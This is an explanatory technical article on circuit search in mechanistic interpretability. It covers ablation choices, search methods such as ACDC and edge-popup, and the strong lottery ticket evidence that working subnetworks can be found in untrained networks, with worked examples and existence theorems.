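# How much task structure circuit search can find inside untrained networks

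## What is a circuit, and what does circuit search look for?

A circuit is a part of a neural network's computation that researchers have identified, by hand or by automatic search, as performing a given task. Circuit search switches off parts of a network, measures how well the rest still does the task, and keeps a small remainder that does it well. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Very similar searches also find parts that perform well in untrained networks, which makes it harder to say what finding one in a trained network means.

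### A network as a graph

A neural network uses a large set of numbers called weights to turn inputs into outputs. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier neurons and passes it through a simple function. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Before training, random initialisation sets the weights to random values, usually small and scattered around zero. Training then adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's error on examples.

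Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. Two kinds of component then process those lists, layer after layer. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) are blocks of ordinary neurons that work on each position separately. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token values and everything the earlier layers produced (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). At the end, the model converts that sum into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

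Because the total is a sum, the input to any component splits into contributions, one from each earlier component. This makes it natural to draw the transformer as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) splits each head into several nodes and counts about 32,000 edges in the model.

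*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph of a neural network", referring to small groups of meaningful features in an image model. The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model completes a sentence that breaks off just before the recipient's name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". GPT-2 Small scores the correct name, here "Mary", above the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences. The IOI circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

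Researchers found that circuit through a lot of manual work and proposed a role for each part. Automatic search usually returns only the subgraph, and definitions of a circuit have loosened accordingly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, a definition that "intentionally depends on the method".

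### The search problem

Number the removable units of a network from 1 to $n$. A mask $m$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros, where a one keeps the unit and a zero removes it. If $f_m$ is the network that remains, the search problem is

$$\min_{m}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{error}(f_m, x)\big] + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $|m|$ is the number of units kept, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit kept. Some methods fix the number of units in advance and minimise only the error. In both cases the weights stay fixed, and the search can improve its score only by choosing which units to delete.

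Researchers fill in the error term in two ways. One is task loss, the error against the correct answers. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used it to look for the parts of the language model BERT that could label parts of speech or parse sentences. The other is distance from the full model's own output, for which the usual measure is the KL divergence:

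$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_m) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_m(y)}$$

This is zero when the full model's probabilities $p$ and the masked model's probabilities $p_m$ agree, and it grows as they part.

The two targets can reward different masks. Task loss doesn't depend on what the full model does, so a mask can score well by doing the task better than the model, or by doing a task at which the model fails. Conmy and colleagues saw a subgraph outperform the full model in an early version of their method, which maximised the logit difference (the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one) on the IOI task. During a single run, the subgraph's logit difference ranged between 1.5 and 5.0, while the full model's is about 3.6. The search also dropped heads that reduce the logit difference, although these heads are part of what the model computes.

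*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) objects that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task, and prefers plain task accuracy. That seems fair for testing whether part of a model can do the task, but it is less helpful for learning how the model itself does it. For an untrained network, the choice of measure is close to decisive because the network's own output is noise. Searching for the mask that best reproduces that noise does not favour masks that do the task, whereas a search on task loss may find one.

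### What a mask removes, and what goes in its place

Granularity, the size of the units that a mask keeps or removes, determines how many choices the search has. Cao and colleagues masked BERT's 72 main weight matrices at several levels. The mask has 72 entries for whole matrices, about 55,000 for neurons, and about 42 million for single weights. In GPT-2 Small, masking whole heads and MLP layers gives 156 yes-or-no choices, and masking edges gives tens of thousands.

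Granularity also matters when scoring the finished circuit. Many studies select edges but then test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the chosen nodes switched back on. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this test with one that keeps only the selected edges, using a copying task in five models. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Removing a unit means putting something else where its output was, and researchers call this ablation. Three replacements are common:

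- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Deleting a single weight amounts to the same thing for that weight's contribution.
- Mean ablation uses the unit's average output over a set of reference prompts.
- Corrupted-input ablation, also called resampling or patching, uses the output that the unit produced on a different prompt, typically one with the crucial detail changed.

Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may depend on a unit's average output as a kind of constant, and zeroing gave noisy results. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same templates but three unrelated names, which erases who is named but preserves the fact that a name belongs there. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the task a circuit must perform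 depends on the ablation. Mean and corrupted-input ablation delete only the information that varies between prompts, so the ablated components still supply the grammar and the circuit has to supply only the name. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to supply everything. The seven earlier studies they surveyed used seven different procedures.

Yu and colleagues take the strict side here too, arguing that patched values keep traces of the original input. When they removed everything outside well-known circuits, performance fell to near-random levels. Researchers still dispute whether this counts against the circuits or against zero ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, reports several checks instead of one score, partly because changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

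### Three families of search

With 32,000 edges there are $2^{32{,}000}$ possible masks, so every practical method takes a shortcut.

The greedy approach removes one edge at a time. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it replaces each incoming edge in turn with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it keeps the edge. On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. The method is slow because it tests each edge separately, and the result can depend on the order of testing. In a toy network where either of two heads was enough, ACDC removed the first one it tried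 and then had to keep the other.

Gradient-based importance scores replace those separate tests with an estimate. For a component with output $C(x)$ on the normal prompt and $C(x')$ on the corrupted one, the score is

$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i)-C(x'_i)\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

where $F$ is the error measure. In words, the score multiplies how much the output would change by how sensitive the error is to such a change. A forward and a backward pass give the scores of all components or edges together, and the search keeps the top $k$. The price is a straight-line approximation, made with everything else still in place, which ignores how the effect of one removal depends on the others.

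Learned masks use gradient descent to choose which parts of the network to keep. The method freezes the weights, gives every unit an adjustable number between 0 and 1, trains these numbers to minimize error plus a size penalty, and rounds them at the end. Cao and colleagues' subnetwork probing does this for weights and neurons, and trains a small classifier at the same time. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to edges. Each edge's mask value $z$ blends the normal signal $y$ with the corrupted one $\tilde{y}$ as $zy + (1-z)\tilde{y}$, so that an edge fades out gradually during training. This scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and 0.04% of them matched the full model's performance on a logic task.

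The families overlap, and some newer methods do not fit them. For instance, *MechRL* (2026) describes a policy trained with reinforcement learning to choose which edges to cut.

### Two units that cancel

A very small network shows what all of these scores can miss. Its input $x$ is either +1 or −1, and the task is to answer "plus" for +1 and "minus" for −1. The network adds up its units' outputs to get a sum $o$ and answers "plus" with probability $1/(1+e^{-o})$. When $o$ is 0, the two answers are equally likely, and when $o$ is 3, the network answers "plus" 95% of the time.

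Unit A outputs $3x$. Unit B reverses the sign of A's output, which gives $-3x$. The two outputs always sum to 0, so the full network's accuracy is at chance. With B zeroed, the sum is $3x$ and the answer is right 95% of the time.

Now add a unit C, which takes $x$ directly and also outputs $3x$. The full network's total is $3x - 3x + 3x = 3x$, so the network does the task.

| Network | Units kept | Total | Task loss | KL divergence from full network |
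|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | both | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A, B | A | 3x | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| A, B | none | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A, B, C | all | 3x | 0.05 | 0 |
| A, B, C | A | 3x | 0.05 | 0 |
| A, B, C | C | 3x | 0.05 | 0 |

In the two-unit network, the result depends on the target. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, minimizing task loss selects A, which scores 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, against 0.69 for the empty mask. Minimizing KL divergence selects the empty mask, which matches the full network's guessing and incurs no penalty. Corrupted-input ablation makes A look even better than zeroing does. B outputs $+3x$ on the opposite input, so A with that replacement reaches $6x$.

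In the three-unit network the better target no longer helps. A alone and C alone both reproduce the full network perfectly, at the same size. To tell them apart one has to leave the network running and remove a single unit. Without A, B has nothing to reverse and drops to zero, and the total stays at $3x$. Without C, the total is 0 and the network guesses. C carries the task, and B erases A's contribution every time. (A gradient score for whole units would get this right, because any rise in A brings an equal fall in B. A score for the single edge from A to the output would not, because that edge bypasses B.)

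A circuit's standalone performance is how well it does the task when everything outside it is ablated. Its in-context function is what it does while the whole network runs normally. This term is unrelated to in-context learning from a prompt. A and C have equal standalone performance, but A contributes nothing when the whole network runs normally.

Real transformers contain parts of this kind. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and neurons clear information from the residual stream by adding its negative. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found "negative" heads that consistently lower the correct name's score, and backup heads that copy the name to the output only when the regular copying heads are ablated. Ablating the regular heads in a test would therefore make the backup heads appear to do copying that they do not normally do.

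Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether KL scores, computed with a circuit's surroundings replaced, identify the better of two circuits. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automatic methods had found for four language tasks. They counted a circuit as better if it agreed more with the model's answers on new prompts or, on the year task, gave more valid answers. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the worse circuit had the better KL score, though the difference in performance was usually small, averaging one or two percentage points. When they fed some of the intact model's signals back in around the circuits, the KL ranking reversed to favour the better circuit in 96 of 100 selected cases, so the replaced surroundings were affecting the scores. However, they also judged which circuit was better with the surroundings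 replaced, so the study compares two measures of standalone performance and does not measure how the circuits function inside the intact model.

The two-unit network raises a more basic problem, because it could exist without any training. A and B could be two units whose random weights happen to oppose each other. A large random network contains an enormous number of such coincidences, and a search can delete whatever interferes with them. Edge-popup, an algorithm that learns a score for every weight and keeps the highest-scoring ones, finds working subnetworks in random weights. Conmy and colleagues ran their methods on networks with shuffled weights because of this concern. If a search would also have succeeded on random weights, its success on a trained network cannot show what the network learned in training.

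## Can search find a working subnetwork in random weights?

Search can find working subnetworks in random weights. Since 2019, researchers have frozen networks at their random starting values, searched for weights to delete, and produced image classifiers and translation models that perform well, in some cases about as well as trained networks. Such a subnetwork is called a strong lottery ticket, and the mask that selects it is called a supermask. The term "lottery ticket" comes from an earlier finding about subnetworks that still need training, and readers often confuse the two kinds of subnetwork.

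### The original lottery ticket still needs training

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, started from a puzzle about pruning, which means deleting weights from a network to make it smaller. Engineers could often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. Yet when they trained the same small network from scratch, it did worse. Frankle and Carbin found starting weights from which the small network does learn well, using this procedure:

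1. Give the full network random starting weights and record them.
2. Train it.
3. In each layer, delete the weights that ended up closest to zero.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their recorded starting values.
5. Train the survivors.

They usually repeated steps 2 to 4 over several rounds, deleting some weights each time. The "winning tickets" were often less than 10–20% of the original size and matched or beat the full network's accuracy. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. The starting values mattered, because with the same mask but fresh random weights, the small network took 2.51 times as long as the ticket to reach that point and ended half a percentage point less accurate.

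Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights, $m$ a mask, and $\odot$ entry-by-entry multiplication. The original lottery ticket hypothesis is that some sparse $m$ exists for which the network $f(x; m \odot \theta_0)$, once trained, is at least as accurate as the full trained network and takes no longer to train. This is a claim about good starting points for training, so a winning ticket may be useless before training. The strong version is that, for some sparse $m$, $f(x; m \odot \theta_0)$ already does the task without training. "Lottery ticket hypothesis" without "strong" usually refers to the original version, as it does in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

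Researchers later tested which parts of the starting point matter. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that tickets still trained well when every surviving weight was replaced with a constant that kept the weight's original sign. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) describes tests on several architectures with reshuffled masks and redrawn weights. For vision transformers, only the original mask combined with the original weights gave high accuracy.

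### Supermasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested the tickets before step 5, without retraining. An untrained network gets about 10% of handwritten digits right, which is chance. Applying the winning ticket's mask to the same untrained network raised its accuracy to nearly 40%.

Their explanation is that deleting weights partly trains the network. The mask removes weights that finished training near zero, many of which had been shrinking, so setting those to zero moves them in the same direction as training did. A rule that keeps weights that ended up large and did not change sign does better, reaching 80% on the digits and 24% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. These masks still require training the network first, because the results of training determine which random weights to keep.

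They then learned the mask directly, without first training the weights. Each weight $w$ has an adjustable number $m$, which a sigmoid function turns into a keep-probability $p$ between 0 and 1. On every pass, the network uses $w$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities while the weights stay at their random values. This method reached 95.3% accuracy on the digits. On CIFAR-10 it reached 65.4% with a four-layer convolutional network, compared with 75.4% when the same network's weights were trained.

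Zhou and colleagues narrowed the gap by scaling up the surviving weights in each layer to make up for the deleted ones, and by replacing each random value with a constant of the same sign. With both changes, a six-layer network reached 76.5%, against 78.3% for trained weights. The larger networks also overfitted during mask learning, so the researchers had to stop the search early. A mask over individual weights is evidently flexible enough to pick up peculiarities of the training examples, as trained weights can.

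### Edge-popup, step by step

Because that method draws a new random subnetwork on every pass, a large network practically never uses the same one twice. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that this made the gradients too noisy. Their algorithm, edge-popup, replaces the probabilities with a ranking:

1. Draw random weights and freeze them. Give every weight a score, which also starts out random.
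2. In each layer, keep the $k$% of weights with the highest scores and treat the others as zero.
3. Run a batch of training examples through what remains and compute the loss.
4. Update the scores of all the weights, including those currently left out.
5. Repeat from step 2. At the end, the top $k$% in each layer form the mask.

Step 4 takes some care. Write $w_{uv}$ for the weight on the edge from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, $s_{uv}$ for its score, and $\mathcal{Z}_u$ for the output of $u$. The input to $v$ is

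$$\mathcal{I}_v = \sum_u w_{uv}\,\mathcal{Z}_u\,h(s_{uv})$$

where $h$ is 1 for scores in the top $k$% and 0 for the rest. A tiny change in a score almost never changes the ranking, so $h$ is flat and its true gradient is zero, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Edge-popup therefore uses a straight-through gradient. It applies the hard cut-off when computing the output, but when working backwards it acts as if $h(s)$ were simply $s$. Write $g_v = \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \mathcal{I}_v$ for the derivative of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $v$'s input, and $\alpha$ for the step size. Each score then changes by

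$$\Delta s_{uv} = -\alpha\, g_v\,(w_{uv}\mathcal{Z}_u)$$

The product $w_{uv}\mathcal{Z}_u$ is the signal that the edge carries, or would carry if it were switched on. The derivative gives the direction $v$'s input should move to reduce the loss. An edge whose signal points that way gains score even while it is switched off, so it can "pop up" into the subnetwork later.

Suppose a layer has a single neuron $v$ with four incoming edges, and the algorithm keeps two of them. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\mathcal{I}_v - 1)^2$, so the ideal input is 1, and $\alpha = 0.1$.

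| Edge | Signal $w\mathcal{Z}$ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.500 | 0.464 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.200 | 0.182 |

Edges 1 and 2 begin with the highest scores, so $\mathcal{I}_v = 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$ and the loss is 0.405. The derivative is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$, so each score changes by 0.09 times the edge's signal. Edge 3's score rises above edge 2's, and edge 3 replaces edge 2. The input is now $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$, and the loss falls to 0.005 without any change to the weights.

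Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch, under certain conditions. Suppose edge $i$ replaces edge $j$ at neuron $v$. Edge $i$ had the lower score before the update and has the higher one after it, so it must have gained more. By the update rule, that means

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathcal{I}_v}\big(w_{iv}\mathcal{Z}_i - w_{jv}\mathcal{Z}_j\big) < 0$$

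The bracket equals the change in $v$'s input caused by the swap. Multiplying it by the derivative gives the change in the loss to a first approximation, which is negative. The proof assumes that the rest of the subnetwork stays the same and that the swap is small enough for a linear approximation to hold. If edge 3 had carried a signal of 2.0, the swap would still have happened, but the input would have jumped to 2.5 and the loss would have risen to 1.125. The theorem also covers only the current batch, so it does not guarantee that the search ends at a good mask.

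The procedure is nearly the same as learned-mask methods for finding circuits, such as subnetwork probing, except that those methods start from a trained model's weights. The search is itself a full training process. In these experiments, it went through the labelled images 100 times and adjusted a score for each weight. Only the weights are untrained, and the mask can contain a lot of information about the task.

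### Results on ImageNet

The strongest evidence comes from ImageNet, a standard test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Ramanujan and colleagues searched three random networks from the ResNet family, keeping 30% of the weights in each. They tested weights drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and weights that had the same size within each layer but random signs.

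| Network | Weights kept | Gaussian weights | Constant size, random sign | Same network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6M | 61.7% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 13M | 66.2% | 72.3% | not reported |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6M | 68.0% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The result people usually quote is that the best subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more parameters (21.8 million). This result depends on searching a much larger random network, with 69 million weights. Training all 69 million gave 78.1%, almost five points more than the subnetwork.

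Random layers with a trained classifier on top are a common baseline, and a trained final layer could have explained much of the success. But Ramanujan and colleagues left the first and last layers random too. They also froze the adjustable parameters of batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers, at their default values. Batch normalisation still computes statistics from the data, which could help. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) ran edge-popup on a convolutional network without batch normalisation, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for the search. It reached 46.2% accuracy, far below the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, which used far more images, but well above the 9.2% from random masks that kept the same number of weights.

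Three other choices strongly affected the results:

- **Width.** As Ramanujan and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 networks, the gap between the subnetwork and the trained network shrank, and in a wide enough six-layer network it closed. The extra weights in the subnetwork don't fully explain this. When they widened the network but kept the size of the subnetwork constant, accuracy still rose, so a larger pool to choose from helps by itself.
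- **The share kept.** Keeping nearly all the weights leaves the random network almost as it was, and keeping very few leaves too little to work with. The best results came with between 30% and 70% kept. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible subnetworks is largest when half the weights stay.
- **The weight distribution.** ResNet-50 gained seven points from constant-size weights. On CIFAR-10, changing the usual Gaussian scheme to one with a smaller spread lowered accuracy sharply. On ImageNet, it helped to scale up the weights to offset the missing ones.

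Strong tickets are therefore easier to find in some random networks than in others. Anyone comparing a trained network with an untrained one has to choose the untrained network's weight distribution, and that choice alone can change the result by several points.

### Random transformers

Search also finds working subnetworks in transformers, the subject of most circuit research. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) applied edge-popup's scores and straight-through gradient to machine translation. A standard translation transformer has six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. Shen and colleagues drew random weights for a single layer and reused them throughout the stack, with a different mask for each layer. Keeping 50% of the weights worked best.

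They tested German-to-English translation on a small dataset (IWSLT14) and English-to-German on a much larger one (WMT14). They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better).

| Model | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Everything random | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Random layer, trained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| Random layer of double width, trained embeddings | 34.14 | 25.24 |
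| Fully trained, standard width | 34.66 | 27.51 |

In the first row, even the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for the words) and the final output layer are random and masked. That model reaches 85% of the trained model's score on the small dataset and 63% on the large one. The third row's figures are higher, at 98% and 92%, but its embeddings came from models that had already learned the same translation tasks, so the network's inputs contained the results of training. Its random layer was also twice as wide as the trained one.

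Reusing one random layer worked about as well as drawing separate random weights for each layer. The masks made the layers do different things.

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) applied edge-popup to language modelling, using randomly initialised GPT-2 models in three sizes, up to GPT-2 medium with roughly 350 million parameters. The models predicted Wikipedia text with 30% of their weights kept. Multiplying the random query and key weights, which determine where each attention head looks, by about 2.8 lowered the loss at all three sizes and brought it closer to the loss of trained models. This factor came from the paper's proof that large enough random attention layers contain good subnetworks, and much higher or lower values gave worse results.

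One of the three was GPT-2 Small, the architecture in which researchers found the circuit for indirect object identification, so the result is directly relevant to circuit search. However, the search chose among GPT-2 Small's more than 100 million individual weights, while a circuit search over heads or edges has far fewer choices. Loss on ordinary text also averages over many kinds of prediction, so a subnetwork could do fairly well on it and still fail to pick the right name at the end of a sentence.

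Other recent work applies masks to large models with trained weights. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents a method that learns which weights to delete from a fully fine-tuned language model. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies a similar method to models that handle both images and text, using the same kind of scores and straight-through gradient as edge-popup. These masks are not strong lottery tickets, because their performance can depend on what the weights learned in training.

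### Existing and being findable

Wide enough random networks provably contain accurate subnetworks, but the proofs don't show which weights to keep. Christopherson and colleagues argue that finding the subnetworks, or extraction, is now the harder problem. They tested this with small networks that classify pictures of clothing into ten categories (FashionMNIST). All methods started from the same three sets of random weights and used 5,000 training images. Sparsity is the share of weights deleted, and every score comes from the random weights with a mask applied.

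| How the mask was chosen | 50% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| SNIP | 9.0% | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| Edge-popup | 84.0% | 77.7% | 60.6% |
| Movement pruning, then weights reset | 79.4% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

With half the weights kept, edge-popup finds a subnetwork with 84.0% accuracy, about what the full network achieves after training (84.5%). Random masks stay near chance, so deleting weights does not by itself produce this accuracy. Edge-popup's accuracy drops at higher sparsity, falling 17 points between 90% and 95% sparsity.

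SNIP uses a few batches to estimate how much each weight matters to the loss, then deletes the least important weights in a single step. Its estimates resemble the gradient-based importance scores that circuit researchers use. On these random networks, SNIP found no strong tickets, meaning subnetworks that work without training, but its masks were still good starting points for training. At 90% sparsity, SNIP's network reached 83.2% accuracy after the remaining weights were trained, compared with 83.0% for a random mask.

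The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that extraction is the bottleneck, because it shows that the random networks contained better subnetworks than edge-popup found at the same size. Movement pruning trains weights and mask together. Christopherson and colleagues kept its masks and reset the weights to their random starting values. At 95% sparsity, those masks averaged 71.9%, though with a wide spread across the three runs, while edge-popup reached 60.6% on the same random networks.

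Part of the difficulty is that edge-popup requires the user to set in advance what share of each layer to keep. When Christopherson and colleagues varied those shares, its accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%. That range somewhat overstates the problem, because some settings kept only 1% of a layer and others 80%. Still, a three-layer network with 950 weights has over 18 million possible combinations of shares, and there is no known rule for choosing a good one.

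Their own method, double-scoring, determines each layer's density during the search. It gives each layer as many dummy scores, which correspond to no weight, as it has real ones. The algorithm ranks real and dummy scores together, keeps the top half, and then discards any dummies in that half. The dummy scores receive no gradient. The more real scores rise above them, the more weights the layer keeps. For sparser masks, the user lowers the fraction of scores kept across the whole network.

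Double-scoring's headline scores of 82.7% and 78.0% overstate its advantage over edge-popup because its masks missed their sparsity targets. They deleted 81.3% and 90.0% of the weights instead of 90% and 95%. At a true 90% sparsity, double-scoring's 78.0% is about level with edge-popup's 77.7%. The CIFAR-10 test, which gave both methods the same sparsity, was also close, with 46.7% against 46.2% in one setting and 41.8% against 42.8% in the other. Double-scoring has the benefit of avoiding a long search over layer densities, but it has not been shown to find better subnetworks than a well-tuned edge-popup.

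Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, changed the gradient instead. They multiply each frozen weight by a gate

$$z = \max\big(0, \min(1, \mu + \epsilon)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is learned and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The gate can take any value from 0 to 1 during the search, so ordinary gradients work without the straight-through shortcut. A penalty on the expected number of open gates encourages deletion, and at the end each weight stays if its $\mu$ is above zero. On CIFAR-10, a random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% with 90.5% of its weights deleted, and a random vision transformer reached 76% with 90% deleted. Their comparison figure for edge-popup is also 88%, but at 50% sparsity, so it remains unclear how edge-popup would have done with as few weights.

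In circuit research, an untrained network may still contain a working circuit when a search method fails to find one. On the clothing task, SNIP scored at chance on the same random weights from which edge-popup extracted a classifier nearly as good as a trained network.

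## Why do large random networks contain such subnetworks?

A network with $n$ weights has $2^n$ possible masks, so even a modest random network contains an enormous number of subnetworks. Ramanujan and colleagues built an informal explanation of strong lottery tickets on this fact. Suppose that some trained network does the task well. Let $q$ be the probability that one particular subnetwork of the random network has weights close enough to the trained ones to do equally well. If there are $S$ such candidates, the probability that all of them fail is about

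$$(1-q)^S$$

The probability $q$ is extremely small, but $S$ doubles with each extra weight. For example, if $q$ is $10^{-30}$ and every mask counts as a candidate, the probability that all candidates fail is nearly 100% with 90 weights, about 28% with 100, and practically zero with 105.

### What is missing from the counting argument

The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, but they all share the same weights. For example, if we draw ten random weights between −1 and 1 and look for a subset whose sum is within 0.1 of −0.5, a typical subset has about a 6% chance of qualifying. There are 1,024 subsets, so the formula puts the probability that none qualifies below one in $10^{25}$. But in about one in 1,024 draws, all ten weights are positive, so no subset can qualify. Ramanujan and colleagues also made their argument for networks of unlimited width, so it doesn't show how large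 a real network must be.

Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, show how to repair the argument for sums of random numbers. If $Y$ is the number of subsets that work, then

$$\Pr(Y>0)\;\ge\;\frac{(\mathbb{E}[Y])^2}{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]}$$

The right-hand side is small when successes come in clumps, as they would if one lucky weight made thousands of subsets work at once. Natale and colleagues prove that the clumping is mild. If one randomly chosen subset hits the target, another subset's chance of hitting it rises by at most a constant factor, provided there are enough random numbers. The counting idea therefore still works, but with a weaker guarantee than the formula suggests.

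### The first existence theorem

The first proof for networks of a definite size came from Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. It concerns networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. The target is any such network with $L$ layers that meets these conditions:

- The input, as a list of numbers, has length at most 1.
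- No layer's weight matrix can make a signal longer (its spectral norm is at most 1).
- No single weight is larger than $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer.

The random network has $2L$ layers, with weights drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. Its width is polynomial in the target's size and in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With high probability, some mask then brings the random network's output within $\varepsilon$ of the target's on every permitted input. The mask keeps as many weights as the target has, up to a constant factor.

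The proof works by keeping random weights that nearly equal the target weights and deleting the rest. A random number between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of a given target, so about 300 draws are needed for a 95% chance of at least one match. Ten times the precision requires ten times as many draws. The actual construction requires even more, because two random weights in a row must both have suitable values.

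Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) calculate in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* that, for a target with ten layers of 100 neurons and an error of 0.01, the bound is as many as $2\times10^{15}$ random neurons per target weight. Such a bound cannot explain the experiments, because the random network that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet had only about three times as many weights.

### Adding random weights together

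In June 2020, Orseau and colleagues reduced the requirement to a logarithm, and Pensia, Nagle and colleagues independently did the same in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*. Both groups let several random weights add up to one target weight. A set of $k$ random numbers has $2^k$ subsets, so each extra number doubles the sums available.

Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random draws are 0.81, −0.52, 0.33, −0.14, 0.07 and 0.62, in that order. Any subset of the draws is allowed, including the empty one, whose sum is 0.

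| Draws available | Subsets | Closest sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.81 − 0.52 = 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.81 − 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Combining five draws gives a precision that would usually take dozens or hundreds of draws if only one could be used. The sixth draw doesn't improve the precision, but it creates a second solution, since all the draws except 0.81 also sum to 0.36. Quite different masks can therefore produce the same effective weight.

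If the sums were evenly spaced, about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ draws would be enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of every target. Real sums bunch together and leave gaps, but a theorem that George Lueker proved in 1998 shows that this costs only a constant factor. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent random numbers, evenly distributed between −1 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the permitted probability of failure. If

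$$n \ge C\log\frac{2}{\min\{\varepsilon,\delta\}}$$

for a certain constant $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every target between −0.5 and 0.5 has a subset whose sum is within $\varepsilon$ of it.

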